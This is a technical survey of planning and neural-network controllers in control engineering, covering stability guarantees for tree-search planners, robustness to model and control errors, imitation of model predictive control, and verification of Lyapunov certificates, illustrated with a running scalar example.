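A car's controller chooses a gear, which is discrete, and a throttle position, which is continuous. *An optimistic planning algorithm for switched discrete-time LQR* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes TROOP for such problems. The system has several *modes*, such as gears, each with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Once the sequence of modes is fixed, a formula gives the best continuous controls. This formula is the matrix version of replacing K with 1 + 4K/(1 + K) in the running example. The tree therefore branches only over modes, and the planner doesn't need to discretize the continuous controls.

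TROOP also adds an estimate of the remaining cost at each leaf. For every mode and control, the estimate must not exceed the stage cost plus the estimate at the next state. This reverses the inequality in Bertsekas's sufficient condition for stability. In the running example, Kx² meets TROOP's condition only for K up to 4.236. The estimate must be low so that the search can discard a high-cost branch without risking the loss of the optimal path. Low estimates were dangerous with short lookahead, but a minimum search depth restores stability.

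For one state and stage cost x² + u², suppose the optimal cost is at most P̄x² and the leaf estimate is Px². Set α = 1/P̄ and α₀ = 1/(P̄ − P). The closed loop is exponentially stable if the search plans d > 1 steps with

(1 − α)ᵈ⁻¹ < αα₀.

A better estimate makes α₀ larger and reduces the required depth. In the running example without the control limit, the requirement compares as follows with the formulas of Köhler and colleagues for predictive control:

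| Leaf estimate | Steps required by TROOP's theorem | Steps required by Köhler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 3x² | 8 | 2 |
| 4x² | 2 | 1 |

TROOP can search to the extra depth because it prunes most of the tree. In an example with two states and two modes, the theorem required a search depth of 19 steps. Exhaustive search would need about a million expansions, while TROOP needed 22 on average and never more than 26. It found the optimal cost to machine precision by depth 15. The tests covered states in all directions from the target, which is sufficient because rescaling the state does not change which modes are best. This scaling would not hold with limits on the state or the control, and the theorem does not allow for such limits.

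### Deciding when to stop

A depth fixed in advance has to cover the worst case. Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2020), in *When to stop value iteration*, instead let the computation determine it. As before, V_N(x) is the least cost of N steps from x. Their rule stops at the first N for which

V_N(x) − V_{N−1}(x) ≤ εσ(x).

Dropping the last step from the best N-step plan leaves a valid plan of N − 1 steps, so the difference on the left is at least as large as the last stage cost. If this difference is small, the plan must end close to the target. The rule therefore has much of the same effect as a terminal set without adding a constraint. With the constants a and b from above, the closed loop is exponentially stable for any ε below a²/b. Replacing εσ(x) with a fixed threshold ε guarantees only that the state ends up near the target.

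In the running example without the control limit, ε must be below 0.236. The costs V_N are x², 3x², 4x² and 4.2x². The successive differences are therefore 2x², x² and 0.2x², so the rule can stop at N = 4. The fixed bound needed 12 steps, and the loop actually converges from N = 3.

With the limit |u| ≤ 1 restored, the rule also takes more steps to stop near the edge of the recoverable set. For ε = 0.08, it stops after five steps near the target, seven at x = 0.9 and ten at x = 0.99. From |x| ≥ 1 it never stops, because the state cannot get closer to zero and the last stage cost stays at or above x². A planner with a time limit can treat a failure to stop as a warning that the state may be unrecoverable, although the search may only need more steps.

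The published theorem again assumes that the cost is finite everywhere, and Granzotto and colleagues leave bounded regions to future work. In this example, the argument extends easily to a bounded region. For |x| ≤ 0.99, the optimal cost is at most 11.7x², and 0.08 is below 1/11.7, so the optimal cost falls at every step and the interval is a certified region.

On the two-state system with u and u³, the rule with ε = 0.01 stopped after six iterations, whereas the group's earlier bound required 71. The computation used 909 possible controls and a grid of 340 × 340 states, and the grid limited how close the state got to the target. From σ = 2,000, the state came within about σ = 2 after 40 steps, but more iterations did not bring it much closer. The theorem guarantees convergence to zero only if the minimisation is exact.

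### Pruning at the first step

Bertsekas argues that only the first step of lookahead has to be accurate, and he extends this argument to pruning. He thinks planners can prune later steps with little harm to the policy, but that pruning the first step, which he says is common in Monte Carlo tree search, can seriously damage it. Computational experience with simplified later steps supports this inference from the Newton interpretation, but he does not prove it.

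The running example supports him on the first step. The actions are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with two steps of lookahead and the terminal cost 4.236x². If the search prunes −1 and 1 at the first step, the strongest remaining action is 0.5, and no state with |x| ≥ 0.5 can get closer to the target on that step, even if the second step is perfect.

Now suppose the search prunes −1 and 1 only at the second step. From x = 0.9, the search predicts a cost of 7.8 for a plan that starts with −1, which is far too high. But the best plan that starts with −0.5 has a predicted cost of 21.7, so the planner applies −1, and at the next state it can choose −1 again. The planner still brings the state within 0.25 of the target from every |x| < 1.

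Pruning at later steps does more harm when the leaf estimate is poor. With continuous controls and the earlier flat estimate, which is correct only within 0.5 of the target, the envelope for two-step lookahead extends to 0.772. Keeping only u = 0 at the second step shrinks the envelope to 0.605, beyond which the planner holds the state in place. One-step lookahead does slightly worse, reaching 0.572.

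### Sampled actions and a map of probabilities

A planner that samples its candidate actions randomly prunes some possible first actions by chance. Suppose it samples u uniformly between −1 and 1 in the running example. From a state x between 0 and 1, the next state is recoverable only if u is below 1 − 2x, which is true for a fraction 1 − x of the range. By symmetry, the fraction is 1 − |x| for any recoverable state.

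| State x | Share of actions that keep the state recoverable | Chance that ten samples include one | Samples needed for 99% | Chance that ten samples include one that moves the state closer to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 7 | 94% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 94% | 17 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 65% | 44 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% | 459 | 5% |

At x = 0.9, ten sampled actions have a 65 per cent chance of including one that avoids immediate loss. But many such actions move the state even nearer the edge, and the chance that the ten include one that moves it inwards is only 40 per cent. Additional controls make the problem worse. With three independent copies of the system, all at x = 0.9, only 0.1 per cent of joint actions avoid immediate loss in all three, and the planner would need 4,603 samples for a 99 per cent chance of finding one.

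These figures assume that the planner correctly identifies any good action it samples. Even then, there is no sharp boundary between states that work and states that fail. If the planner draws fresh samples at every step, every sample may push the state outwards for several steps in a row. Such a run is very unlikely near the target but certain to happen over unlimited time, so strictly speaking the envelope is empty. A more useful description is a map that gives, for each starting state, the probability that the state remains recoverable for a stated number of steps.

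A simple remedy is to add one fixed candidate to the random ones, such as the control −1.618x clamped to the limit. A recoverable action is then always available, and the envelope again extends to |x| < 1 if the planner ranks the candidates correctly.

### Monte Carlo tree search on physical systems

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree through repeated simulations. Each simulation follows a path from the current state, favouring actions that have done well so far but also trying ones it has rarely tried. At the end of the path it adds a node and estimates the remaining cost by simulating further or using a trained network. It then updates the average result of every action on the path. OPmin compares exact path costs, whereas this search compares averages that depend on which simulations it ran.

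*Search-Informed MPPI for Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Monte Carlo Tree Expansion* (2026) lists two main difficulties for robots with continuous dynamics: controlling the growth of the tree and getting informative estimates from a finite number of simulations. The running example shows the second. From x = 0.9, the action −1 leads to 0.8, which is recoverable, and −0.7 leads to 1.1, which is not. Suppose the planner follows each action with one random control and compares how far the resulting states are from zero. With one simulation per action, −0.7 looks better 24.5 per cent of the time. With ten per action, this falls to about 1 per cent.

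Several methods try to limit the tree's growth by representing the continuous problem more compactly. Continuous Monte Carlo Graph Search groups similar states into nodes that share a policy for choosing actions. Tensor Train Tree Search compresses the tree to save computation and memory. Other planners add knowledge of the task, such as rules for avoiding moving obstacles or constraints on where a legged robot can place its feet.

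*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Spectral Expansion for Planning with Dynamical Systems* (Riviere, Lathrop and Chung, 2024) presents Spectral Expansion Tree Search (SETS), which derives its branches from the dynamics. SETS linearises the system around the current state and uses the spectrum of the linear model to build a small discrete problem that approximates the continuous one. The paper proves that the search converges to within a bound of the global optimum for deterministic, differentiable systems, including ones with fewer motors than directions of movement and with rewards that have many local optima. SETS runs in real time and needs no training for each new problem.

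This theorem concerns the quality of the solution and does not establish that a loop that replans at every step converges to a target, or from which starting states. With a strong discount, even the exactly optimal policy can be unstable, as it was in the running example at γ = 0.3. A stability proof would also need a condition that links the cost to the distance from the target, as OPmin's assumptions do.

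The stability theorems for OPmin and TROOP do not apply to AlphaZero-style planners on continuous systems. Both algorithms discard a branch only when a lower bound shows that it cannot be better, and they consider every action or mode at each node they expand. A trained network at the leaves gives no such bound, and sampling may leave out the only action that keeps the state recoverable. AlphaZero's results in chess and Go do not establish stability for these planners either, and Bertsekas cautions that his notion of stability may have no meaning in games.

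## Control errors, model errors and disturbances

The planners described so far predicted the next state exactly and applied exactly the control they computed. In practice, a network that replaces a planner outputs slightly different controls, a learned model mispredicts, and wind or friction disturbs the motion. Each of these makes the next state differ from the predicted one, so the same calculation applies to all three.

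### What an error costs

With an error e added to the running example, the next state is 2x + u + e, where |e| ≤ ε. Near the edge of the recoverable set, full control has to overcome both the growth and the error. From a positive x, the worst next state is 2x − 1 + ε, which is closer to the target only if x < 1 − ε. The edge therefore moves from 1 to 1 − ε, whatever the controller. With ε = 0.1, a state that starts at 0.95 can go to 1.0, then 1.1, and never return. The state escapes only if the errors push it outwards, but no controller can guarantee its return.

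Near the target, the optimal linear controller makes the next state 0.382x + e. Each old error is multiplied by 0.382 at every step and a new one is added, so the errors add up to at most ε(1 + 0.382 + 0.382² + …) = 1.618ε. The controller is guaranteed to bring the state to within 1.618ε of the target, but no closer.

At ε = 0.382 both distances equal 0.618, and for larger ε there is no guarantee for this controller. Near the target, the clamped policy u = −2x cancels the state and leaves only the latest error, so it holds the state within ε and works for any ε below 0.5. The controller with the lowest cost therefore tolerates smaller errors than the clamped policy does.

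A closed loop is *input-to-state stable* if its distance from the target never exceeds the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting distance and decays to zero over time. The second depends only on the largest error and shrinks to zero as that error does. Near the target in the example, the bound after k steps is 0.382ᵏ|x₀| + 1.618ε. Because the control is limited, such a bound can hold only for small errors and for starting points within 1 − ε of the target.

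### A wrong model

Suppose the state really grows by a factor of 2.1 per step while the model uses 2. Full control holds the state where 2.1x − 1 = x, so the edge moves to 0.909. Under the controller −1.618x, the state still converges to zero, because each step multiplies it by 0.482 instead of 0.382. The model error is 0.1x, which vanishes at the target. An engineer who knew only that the error is at most 0.1 for |x| ≤ 1 would put the edge at 0.9, which is nearly right, but would wrongly expect the state to wander up to 0.162 from the target.

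Model error can also leave a planner with no valid plan. The three-step planner with the terminal set |x| ≤ 0.618 can find a valid plan from starting states up to 0.952. From 0.95 it applies full control, and its model predicts a next state of 0.9, but the state goes to 0.995, where no valid plan exists. The N-step planner is guaranteed to stay inside its feasible set only if the error is at most 0.382/2ᴺ, which is 0.191 for one step and 0.048 for three.

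Mittal and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for their learned terminal cost. The planner still converges to a set around the target, but from a smaller region of attraction, if the one-step model error is below a threshold. The threshold is proportional to 1/Lᴺ, where L bounds how much one step can magnify the distance between two states. In the running example L is 2, so this threshold also halves with each planned step. They conclude that a shorter horizon can help when the model is poor.

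The running example gives less support to that conclusion. With an error of 0.1, the three-step planner still works from every |x| < 0.9, while the one-step planner is feasible only up to |x| = 0.809. The three-step planner tolerates less error over its whole feasible set only because that set is larger.

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a wrong model can shrink the envelope. They trained one network to balance a pendulum on a cart using a linear model without friction, and another using a detailed model of their laboratory equipment. They then simulated 80,979 starting states for 40 seconds each. A run succeeded if the pendulum ended upright and the cart never moved more than 0.2 metres from the centre.

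| Controller trained on | Simulated on | Successful starts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

The first two rows use the same controller, so the fall from 33 to 20 per cent comes from the model alone. Xu and Tran concentrated their samples around starts that had already worked, so the percentages are not shares of a fixed region. On the real cart, the controller trained on the linear model failed in three of five runs, one of them after almost 30 seconds, and shook constantly in the other two. A few simulated trajectories had looked much the same on both models, so they did little to predict these problems.

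### Networks that imitate a planner

When a planner is too slow for the system, engineers can solve the planning problem offline from many states and train a network to reproduce the first control of each plan. Alsmeier, Savchenko and Findeisen (2024), in *Neural Horizon Model Predictive Control*, did this for a simulated pendulum on a cart. Their 30-step planner took 160 milliseconds per decision. The network took 0.09 milliseconds and swung the pendulum up with an objective value within 1 per cent of the planner's, but most of the trained networks violated the limit on the control.

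A compromise planner optimises the first eight steps and uses a network to predict the next 22 states. The optimiser still enforces every limit on the first eight steps. The network's training data was generated with state limits tightened by 0.25, so its predictions stay within the real limits if its error is below 0.25. This planner took 53 milliseconds and violated no limits in the simulations, but its guarantee depends on the network's error staying below that bound.

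If a planner would apply κ(x) and the network applies κ(x) + e, the network behaves like the planner with a disturbance e on its control. For example, the earlier policy u = −tanh(1.618x) imitates the clamped −1.618x. The two differ most where the clamp begins, by 1 − tanh(1) = 0.238. Treating the error as a disturbance of up to 0.238 guarantees an envelope up to 0.762, whereas the true edge is 0.895. The guaranteed envelope is smaller because it is calculated with the largest error everywhere, while the actual error is 0.105 at the edge and zero at the target.

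### How many samples an error bound needs

Measuring the error at the training states does not limit it between them. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, close this gap with *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function's output can change as the state changes. Let L_MPC and L_NN be the constants of the planner and the network, ε_D the largest error at any training state, and δ the greatest distance from any state to the nearest training state. Then everywhere

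error ≤ ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) δ.

The proof compares an arbitrary state with the nearest sample. Between these states, the planner's output changes by at most L_MPC δ and the network's by at most L_NN δ. At the sample, the two outputs differ by at most ε_D.

For the clamped −1.618x, suppose both constants are 1.618 and the training error is 0.01. Keeping the total error below 0.05 requires a sample within 0.0124 of every state, and 81 evenly spaced samples between −1 and 1 are enough. In n dimensions, dividing δ by a factor γ takes about γⁿ times as many samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many with four state variables and 4,096 times with twelve. With the same constants and four state variables that each range from −1 to 1, a grid would need about 690 million samples.

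The bound also assumes that the planner has a finite Lipschitz constant, which Alsmeier and colleagues cannot guarantee for nonlinear systems. The one-step planner with the flat estimate has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its control jumps from −0.93 to 0 at x = 0.572. A planner for a car that can pass an obstacle on either side has the same problem, because its control jumps between steering left and steering right. A continuous network that switches between the two must also produce every control in between, including one that steers straight ahead.

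Alsmeier and colleagues trained two small networks on 350 grid points to swing up a pendulum. One network learned only the planner's controls. The other also learned how those controls change with the state, and a penalty kept its weights small.

| Measure | Controls only | Controls and their slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error at a training point | 3.23 | 1.82 |
| Lipschitz constant of the network | 384 | 208 |
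| Largest error during the swing-up | 2.98 | 0.65 |
| Share of the trajectory that broke a limit | 47% | 40% |

Both networks got the pendulum upright. If the grid cells are roughly square, some states lie about 0.2 from the nearest sample. The bound then exceeds 40 even for the better network, whose largest error during the swing-up was 0.65. The bound shows which training changes help, but 350 points are far too few for it to certify this controller. The planner's limits also left no margin for error, so even a small control error could have violated them.

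### Tightening the limits in advance

A planner needs to leave a margin for the errors of a controller that learns to imitate it. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) choose the largest permitted control error ē and tighten the planner's limits to allow for it before generating training data. They assume that the controller measures the state exactly, that the model is exact and smooth, and that some linear controller works near the target.

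The network learns the whole planned sequence of controls. If each control is off by at most ē, the state after i steps deviates from the plan by at most

v₂ē (1 + v₁ + v₁² + … + v₁ⁱ⁻¹),

where v₁ and v₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics with respect to the state and the control. The planner therefore gives up a margin of ē on the control and progressively larger margins on the states. It also shrinks the terminal set so that a deviating plan still ends inside the original one, and the local controller can bring the state back into the smaller set in one step.

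In the running example, v₁ is 2 and v₂ is 1. For ē = 0.01, the deviations are 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15, 0.31 and 0.63. With three planned steps, the certified region shrinks from 0.952 to 0.934. With six, the last deviation, 0.63, exceeds the terminal set's half-width of 0.618, so the method certifies nothing. For a strongly unstable system, this kind of tightening works only with a short horizon or a very small error.

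With the tightened limits, the shifted old plan remains valid despite the errors, so a valid plan exists at every step. The predicted cost then falls at each step by a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the target, minus a constant that depends on ē. Yu and colleagues conclude in Theorem 5 that the state ends up in a bounded set around the target. In Theorem 6, they remove the remaining distance by switching to the linear controller inside the terminal set. If ē is small enough for the cost to fall everywhere outside that set, the state must enter it, and the linear controller then brings it to the target.

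They tested the method on an unstable system with two states, a control limit of 2 and a five-step horizon. Theorem 6 required ē = 0.00026, about one part in 8,000 of the control limit. Such small margins hardly affected the planner, and only 95 points on a fine grid no longer had a valid plan. The network was harder to obtain, with eight hidden layers and a data set of 6 million solved planning problems.

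Yu and colleagues then checked the error bound along closed-loop trajectories from 100,000 random starts. The bound held along the whole trajectory for 90.95 per cent of them. They conclude with 99.999 per cent confidence that it holds for at least 90.47 per cent of all feasible starts. The theorems do not cover the other starts, but the controller may still work there, partly because the check counts errors in planned controls that the controller never applies.

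In a further 500,000 simulated runs, every trajectory converged and none broke a limit. For random starts on the exact model, this puts the failure rate below about 6 in a million with 95 per cent confidence, a much stronger figure than the theorem gave. Neither this figure nor the theorems account for errors in the model. The network was about 74 times faster than the planner, but this system did not need the extra speed, because the planner took only 2 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond sampling interval. Other designs check the network's plan at run time instead of tightening its limits in advance.

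### Tubes around a plan

A learned model has errors, so even a perfectly computed plan predicts the wrong states. *Tube-based* control surrounds the plan with a set of states, the tube, that contains the real state as long as the model error stays within a given bound. The planner keeps the whole tube, not just the planned states, inside the limits.

Without feedback, the tube quickly becomes too wide to be useful. If the model error in the running example is at most 0.05 per step, the tube extends 1.55 to either side of the plan after five steps, beyond the entire recoverable set. If the controller adds −1.618 times the deviation from the plan to each planned control, the deviation never exceeds 1.618 × 0.05 = 0.081. The correction can be as large as 0.131, so the planned controls must eventually stay within ±0.869. With a long enough horizon, a plan exists for every |x| < 0.95, the largest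 range that any controller could guarantee with this error.

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, choose the plan and the feedback together and let the tube's width vary with the model's local accuracy. One network predicts the next state and another predicts the size and direction of the error, which gives an ellipsoid around each prediction. *Conformal prediction* then scales the ellipsoid using the errors on recorded transitions not used to train the networks. If nearly all of these errors fit inside, the next one probably will too, provided it comes from a similar distribution. Recorded transitions near the planned state and control get more weight.

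The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and weakens with time. In the experiments, the permitted chance of a miss was 0.1/15 per step, or 10 per cent over a 15-step plan. The theorem adds the per-step chance at every replanning step, so after 150 steps it guarantees nothing, even if the recorded data match the new situation perfectly.

### Outside the training data

An error bound measured in one region can be badly wrong in another. Suppose the true next state is 2x + 0.3x³ + u, and an engineer fits the model 2x + u to data from |x| ≤ 0.5. The model's largest error on that data is 0.0375. Using that error as the bound puts the edge of the safe set at 0.9625, but the cubic term grows at larger states, and the real edge is 0.829. A system that starts at 0.9 therefore escapes even with maximum control, although 0.9 is inside the computed edge.

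Srinivasan and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a *coverage gap* from the guaranteed probability. The gap grows with the distance to the recorded data and depends on how quickly the distribution of errors changes from place to place. Their theorem assumes a limit on that rate of change, but data from the old region cannot confirm that the limit holds in the new one. Reducing the weight of distant data shrinks the gap but eventually leaves too little evidence for a finite bound. At a miss rate of 0.1/15, a finite bound requires the weights of the recorded points to add up to at least 149, where a point exactly at the planned state and control has weight 1.

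Two simulated experiments measured the effect by comparing planners with no margin, a margin of the same size everywhere, or the state-dependent ellipsoids. In the first, a car whose training data came from two separate strips had to cross the gap between them, where the simulation changed the steering and acceleration and placed an obstacle. In the second, a quadcopter flew past a sphere surrounded by a thin shell of unfamiliar dynamics.

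| Test | No margin | Fixed margin | Ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, inside the training data | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Car, crossing the gap | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Quadcopter, near the shell | 4 of 10 | not reported | 8 of 10 |

In the gap, the car's average prediction error was about seven times as large as inside the training data. The error was nearly the same for all three planners, so the ellipsoids kept the car further from the obstacle without improving the predictions. With ten runs per test, chance could explain the differences in success. The ellipsoids also made each decision take more than twice as long for the car and about three and a half times as long for the quadcopter.

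In another test, the car started and finished outside the training data. At first the prediction errors fell outside the ellipsoids, so the tube's guarantee did not apply. As the car moved, the planner added each new error to its records, and the ellipsoids grew until they contained the errors. This took longer when the planner started with 4,250 recorded transitions than with 2,250, because the old data outweighed the new.

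## Lyapunov certificates for neural controllers

A planner's stability proof can provide a guarantee for a network that imitates the planner. A controller trained from scratch has no such proof, so engineers train a Lyapunov function V alongside it and then run a program, the *verifier*, to prove that V decreases at every step. Once this is proved, V is called a *certificate* for the controller.

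### Training the controller and V together

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build some of the conditions into the networks so that training cannot violate them. They subtract the controller network's output at the target from its output everywhere, then clamp the result, so the control is correct at the target and never exceeds its limit. Their V is the sum of |φ(x) − φ(0)|, where φ is a network, and a weighted sum of absolute values that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.

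The condition at the target is easy to get wrong. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that two earlier methods did not enforce it, so the target was not a resting point of the closed loop and the methods' convergence guarantees were unsound.

Training has to achieve the same two conditions for a certified region as before: wherever V(x) < ρ in the box B, the next state lies in B and V falls by at least the fraction κ. Let F(x) = V(next state) − (1 − κ)V(x), and let H measure how far the next state lies outside B. The loss at x is

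max(0, min( max(0, F(x)) + c₀H, ρ − V(x) )),

where c₀ is a positive weight. The loss is zero if x meets both conditions or if V(x) is at least ρ, which puts x outside the region. In the running example, take the control −1.5x clipped to the limit, V(x) = x² and κ = 0.19. At x = 0.95 the next state is 0.9 and F is 0.079. With ρ = 1 the loss is 0.079. With ρ = 0.8 it is zero, because V(0.95) is 0.90 and the proof no longer has to cover this state.

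The networks could make this loss zero everywhere by shrinking the region to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore choose states they want inside the region and penalise values of V above ρ at those states. Another penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the networks smoother and the final proof easier.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Estimate the lowest value of V on the boundary of B, and set ρ to a multiple of it.
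2. Start from many random states in B and follow the gradient of the loss uphill, staying in B. This is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Any state it finds with a positive loss is a *counterexample*.
3. Add the counterexamples to the training data and adjust both networks to reduce the loss.

Earlier methods ran a slow verifier in every round to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues found that the fast gradient search is enough during training, so the verifier only has to run afterwards. It then uses bisection to search for the largest ρ that it can prove.

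Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, note that training the controller and the Lyapunov function V together from random weights often fails to converge. They first train the controller to imitate the optimal linear controller, then train V for that controller, and finally train both together.

### What happens between the samples

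A loss of zero at every sampled state does not rule out violations between the samples. Suppose a network for the running example applies −1.5x everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.52, where its output bends so that every state from 0.505 to 0.515 moves to 0.51 and stays there. A few ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) can produce this bend. If the samples are 0.02 apart, at 0.50, 0.52 and so on, the loss is zero at all of them. A gradient search would also miss the violation unless it started inside the bend or happened to step into it.

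Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this gap in practice. After the first stage of their training, every simulated trajectory of a cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) and of a planar quadrotor converged, but the gradient search still found states in every trained model where V did not fall. Trajectories through such states may still converge, but this V cannot be used to prove it.

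### Four kinds of verifier

*Sum-of-squares* methods prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. In the running example with V(x) = x², V falls by 0.75x² for |x| ≤ 2/3. For x between 2/3 and 1, it falls by (1 − x)(3x − 1), and both factors are positive there. The proof therefore covers every state between the target and the edge. However, the method needs polynomials, and most neural networks are not polynomials. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree eight needs a matrix with 15 rows for two variables and 495 for eight.

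*Satisfiability solvers*, or SMT solvers, search for a state that breaks the Lyapunov condition until they find one or prove that none exists. One such solver, dReal, accepts functions such as sine and tanh. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used it to certify a neural controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, a system with three state variables. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami point out in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) that dReal uses only the crudest kind of bound and cannot run on graphics processors.

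*Mixed-integer programming* treats a ReLU network as a set of linear pieces. The solver gives each unit an on-off variable and finds the exact worst case over all combinations. In the running example with V(x) = |x|, one such calculation shows that V decreases by at least 0.005 from every state between 0.01 and 0.99, which proves the condition. A network with n undecided units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, although the solver can usually discard most of them. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear, or the engineer must enclose them between linear bounds on many small cells.

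*Bound propagation* takes a box of states and calculates, layer by layer, limits on the network's output. If the limits are too loose to prove the condition, *branch and bound* splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this for thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, and it accepts almost any combination of networks and formulas.

| Verifier | What it accepts | Where it has struggled |
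|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | Polynomials | Neural networks, and sensors such as lidar |
| Satisfiability solver (dReal) | Most nonlinear functions | 11 hours for a system with two state variables, no answer for one with four |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLU networks and piecewise linear dynamics | Six state variables |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | Almost any network or formula | Convergence proofs beyond eight state variables |

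Li and colleagues compared dReal with α,β-CROWN on the same networks. For six systems with two state variables, dReal took between 114 seconds and 11 hours, and α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds.

### Why the boxes shrink at both ends

The running example shows what restricts bound propagation. With V(x) = x² and the control −1.5x clipped to the limit, the envelope is |x| < 1. Let a box of states run from a to a + w, with a > 0.

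The simplest bounds treat each term separately. Near the target, 2x is at most 2a + 2w and the control is at most −1.5a, so the next state is at most 0.5a + 2w. The current state is at least a. The verifier can conclude that V falls if 0.5a + 2w < a, which means

w < a/4.

From x = 2/3 outwards, the control is −1 throughout the box and the next state is at most 2(a + w) − 1. This is below a if

w < (1 − a)/2.

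The boxes therefore have to shrink towards the target and towards the edge. Near the target, the outer end of each box can be at most 25 per cent further from the target than the inner end. Near the edge, each box can cover at most half the remaining distance to 1. No finite number of boxes can reach the target or the edge, and a box of any size that contains the target fails.

Branch and bound splits only the boxes where the proof fails. Starting from a single box between 0.01 and 0.99, it proves the condition with 33 boxes by repeated halving. A grid of equal boxes would need about 400, because every box would have to be as small as those near 0.01.

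Tighter bounds allow wider boxes. The simplest bounds treat 2x and −1.5x as independent, although both depend on the same x. α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds, which preserve this dependence and give the next state near the target exactly, as 0.5x. The permitted width then rises from a/4 to at least a. Wei and colleagues go further by bounding the second and third derivatives of V, which is possible because they use networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output can change.

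Verifiers usually exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and certify a region that stops short of the true edge. Requiring a certain rate of convergence also moves the outer boundary inwards. With κ = 0.19, the certified region for this controller and this V cannot extend beyond |x| = 0.909, however small the boxes are.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that a proof that excludes a neighbourhood of the target does not establish that the state converges to the target itself. In discrete time the state could also jump back out of the neighbourhood, so the proof needs a separate bound on that step. Li and colleagues, who work in continuous time, exclude a small sublevel set of V instead of a box or ball. They prove that every trajectory enters this set in finite time and never leaves it.

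The choice of V can also close the gap. With V(x) = |x| in the running example, linear bounds give a change in V of exactly −0.5x on the whole box from 0 to 2/3. This proves the condition all the way to the target, provided that one side of the box lies exactly at the target. Yang and colleagues changed how α,β-CROWN splits boxes to favour cuts at the target, where F is close to zero and the bounds have to be tightest.

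### Proving the condition only where it matters

Before Yang and colleagues, the usual method was to prove that V falls throughout the box B and then take the largest sublevel set that fits inside. This makes the proof harder than necessary. In the running example, suppose V(x) = x² and B runs from −1.2 to 1.2. At x = 1.1, even full control moves the state to 1.2, so V rises under every controller and the proof fails. The condition of Yang and colleagues applies only where V(x) < ρ, and with ρ just below 1 it certifies almost the entire envelope.

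The older method also makes the region smaller than necessary, because the sublevel set has to stop where it first touches the side of the box. Yang and colleagues give an example with two state variables, in which every state in a square moves a tenth of the way towards the centre at each step. With V as the squared distance from the centre, the older method certifies only the circle that fits inside the square. The new one certifies the whole square, which is 27 per cent larger. With six state variables, the new method's region is 12 times as large as the older method's.

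Yang and colleagues applied the new condition, without retraining, to networks that Wu and others had trained and verified with mixed-integer programming in 2023. It certified larger regions for a pendulum and a car following a path. Verification time was similar for these two systems but fell from 448 to 129 seconds for a cart-pole.

Yang and colleagues also found an error in the earlier group's code for PVTOL, a simplified aircraft with six state variables. The verifier skipped every state in which any of the six variables was below 0.1 in magnitude, when it should have skipped only those in which all six were. It therefore left out 47 per cent of the box instead of a millionth of it. With the error corrected, training no longer succeeded. A formal proof covers only the states the program checks, and a mistake of this kind does not show up in the verifier's output.

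Yang and colleagues report that verifying their own controllers took 33 seconds for the pendulum, 39 seconds for the car, and 1.1 hours for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. For the quadrotor, the gradient search always found counterexamples when they required V to fall throughout the box, so the older condition was impossible to prove.

They also certified controllers that do not measure the whole state. A second network, the *observer*, estimates the state from sensor readings, and the proof treats the estimation errors as additional state variables. One of these controllers balances a pendulum while measuring only its angle. Another uses lidar distance measurements to keep a quadrotor at a constant height. The quadrotor has four state variables and four estimation errors, and its proof took 8.9 hours.

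The networks are tiny by the standards of machine learning. The controller for the six-variable quadrotor has two layers of eight units, or about 150 weights, and its V is quadratic. The pendulum and the car use larger networks, with four layers of eight units for the controller and three layers of 16, 16 and 8 units for V.

### Training on the bounds themselves

Counterexample training removes violations at individual states but does not tighten the verifier's bounds. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on boxes of states instead of individual states. For each box, they compute an upper bound on the violation, using the same kind of linear bounds as the final verifier. Ordinary gradient training can reduce this upper bound because it depends smoothly enough on the weights.

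The boxes cover all of B from the start. After each pass through the data, the program splits every box it cannot yet verify, along the direction that reduces the loss most. The final verifier then starts from these boxes, so it does not have to repeat the splitting.

| System | State variables | Region, Yang and colleagues | Time | Region, Shi and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 239 | 33 s | 505 | 1.8 s |
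| Car following a path | 2 | 18.3 | 39 s | 20.8 | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 6.3 | 94 s | 12.2 | 5.3 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.3 | 1.1 h | 54.4 | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.0000000067 | 8.9 h | 0.0000011 | 0.8 h |

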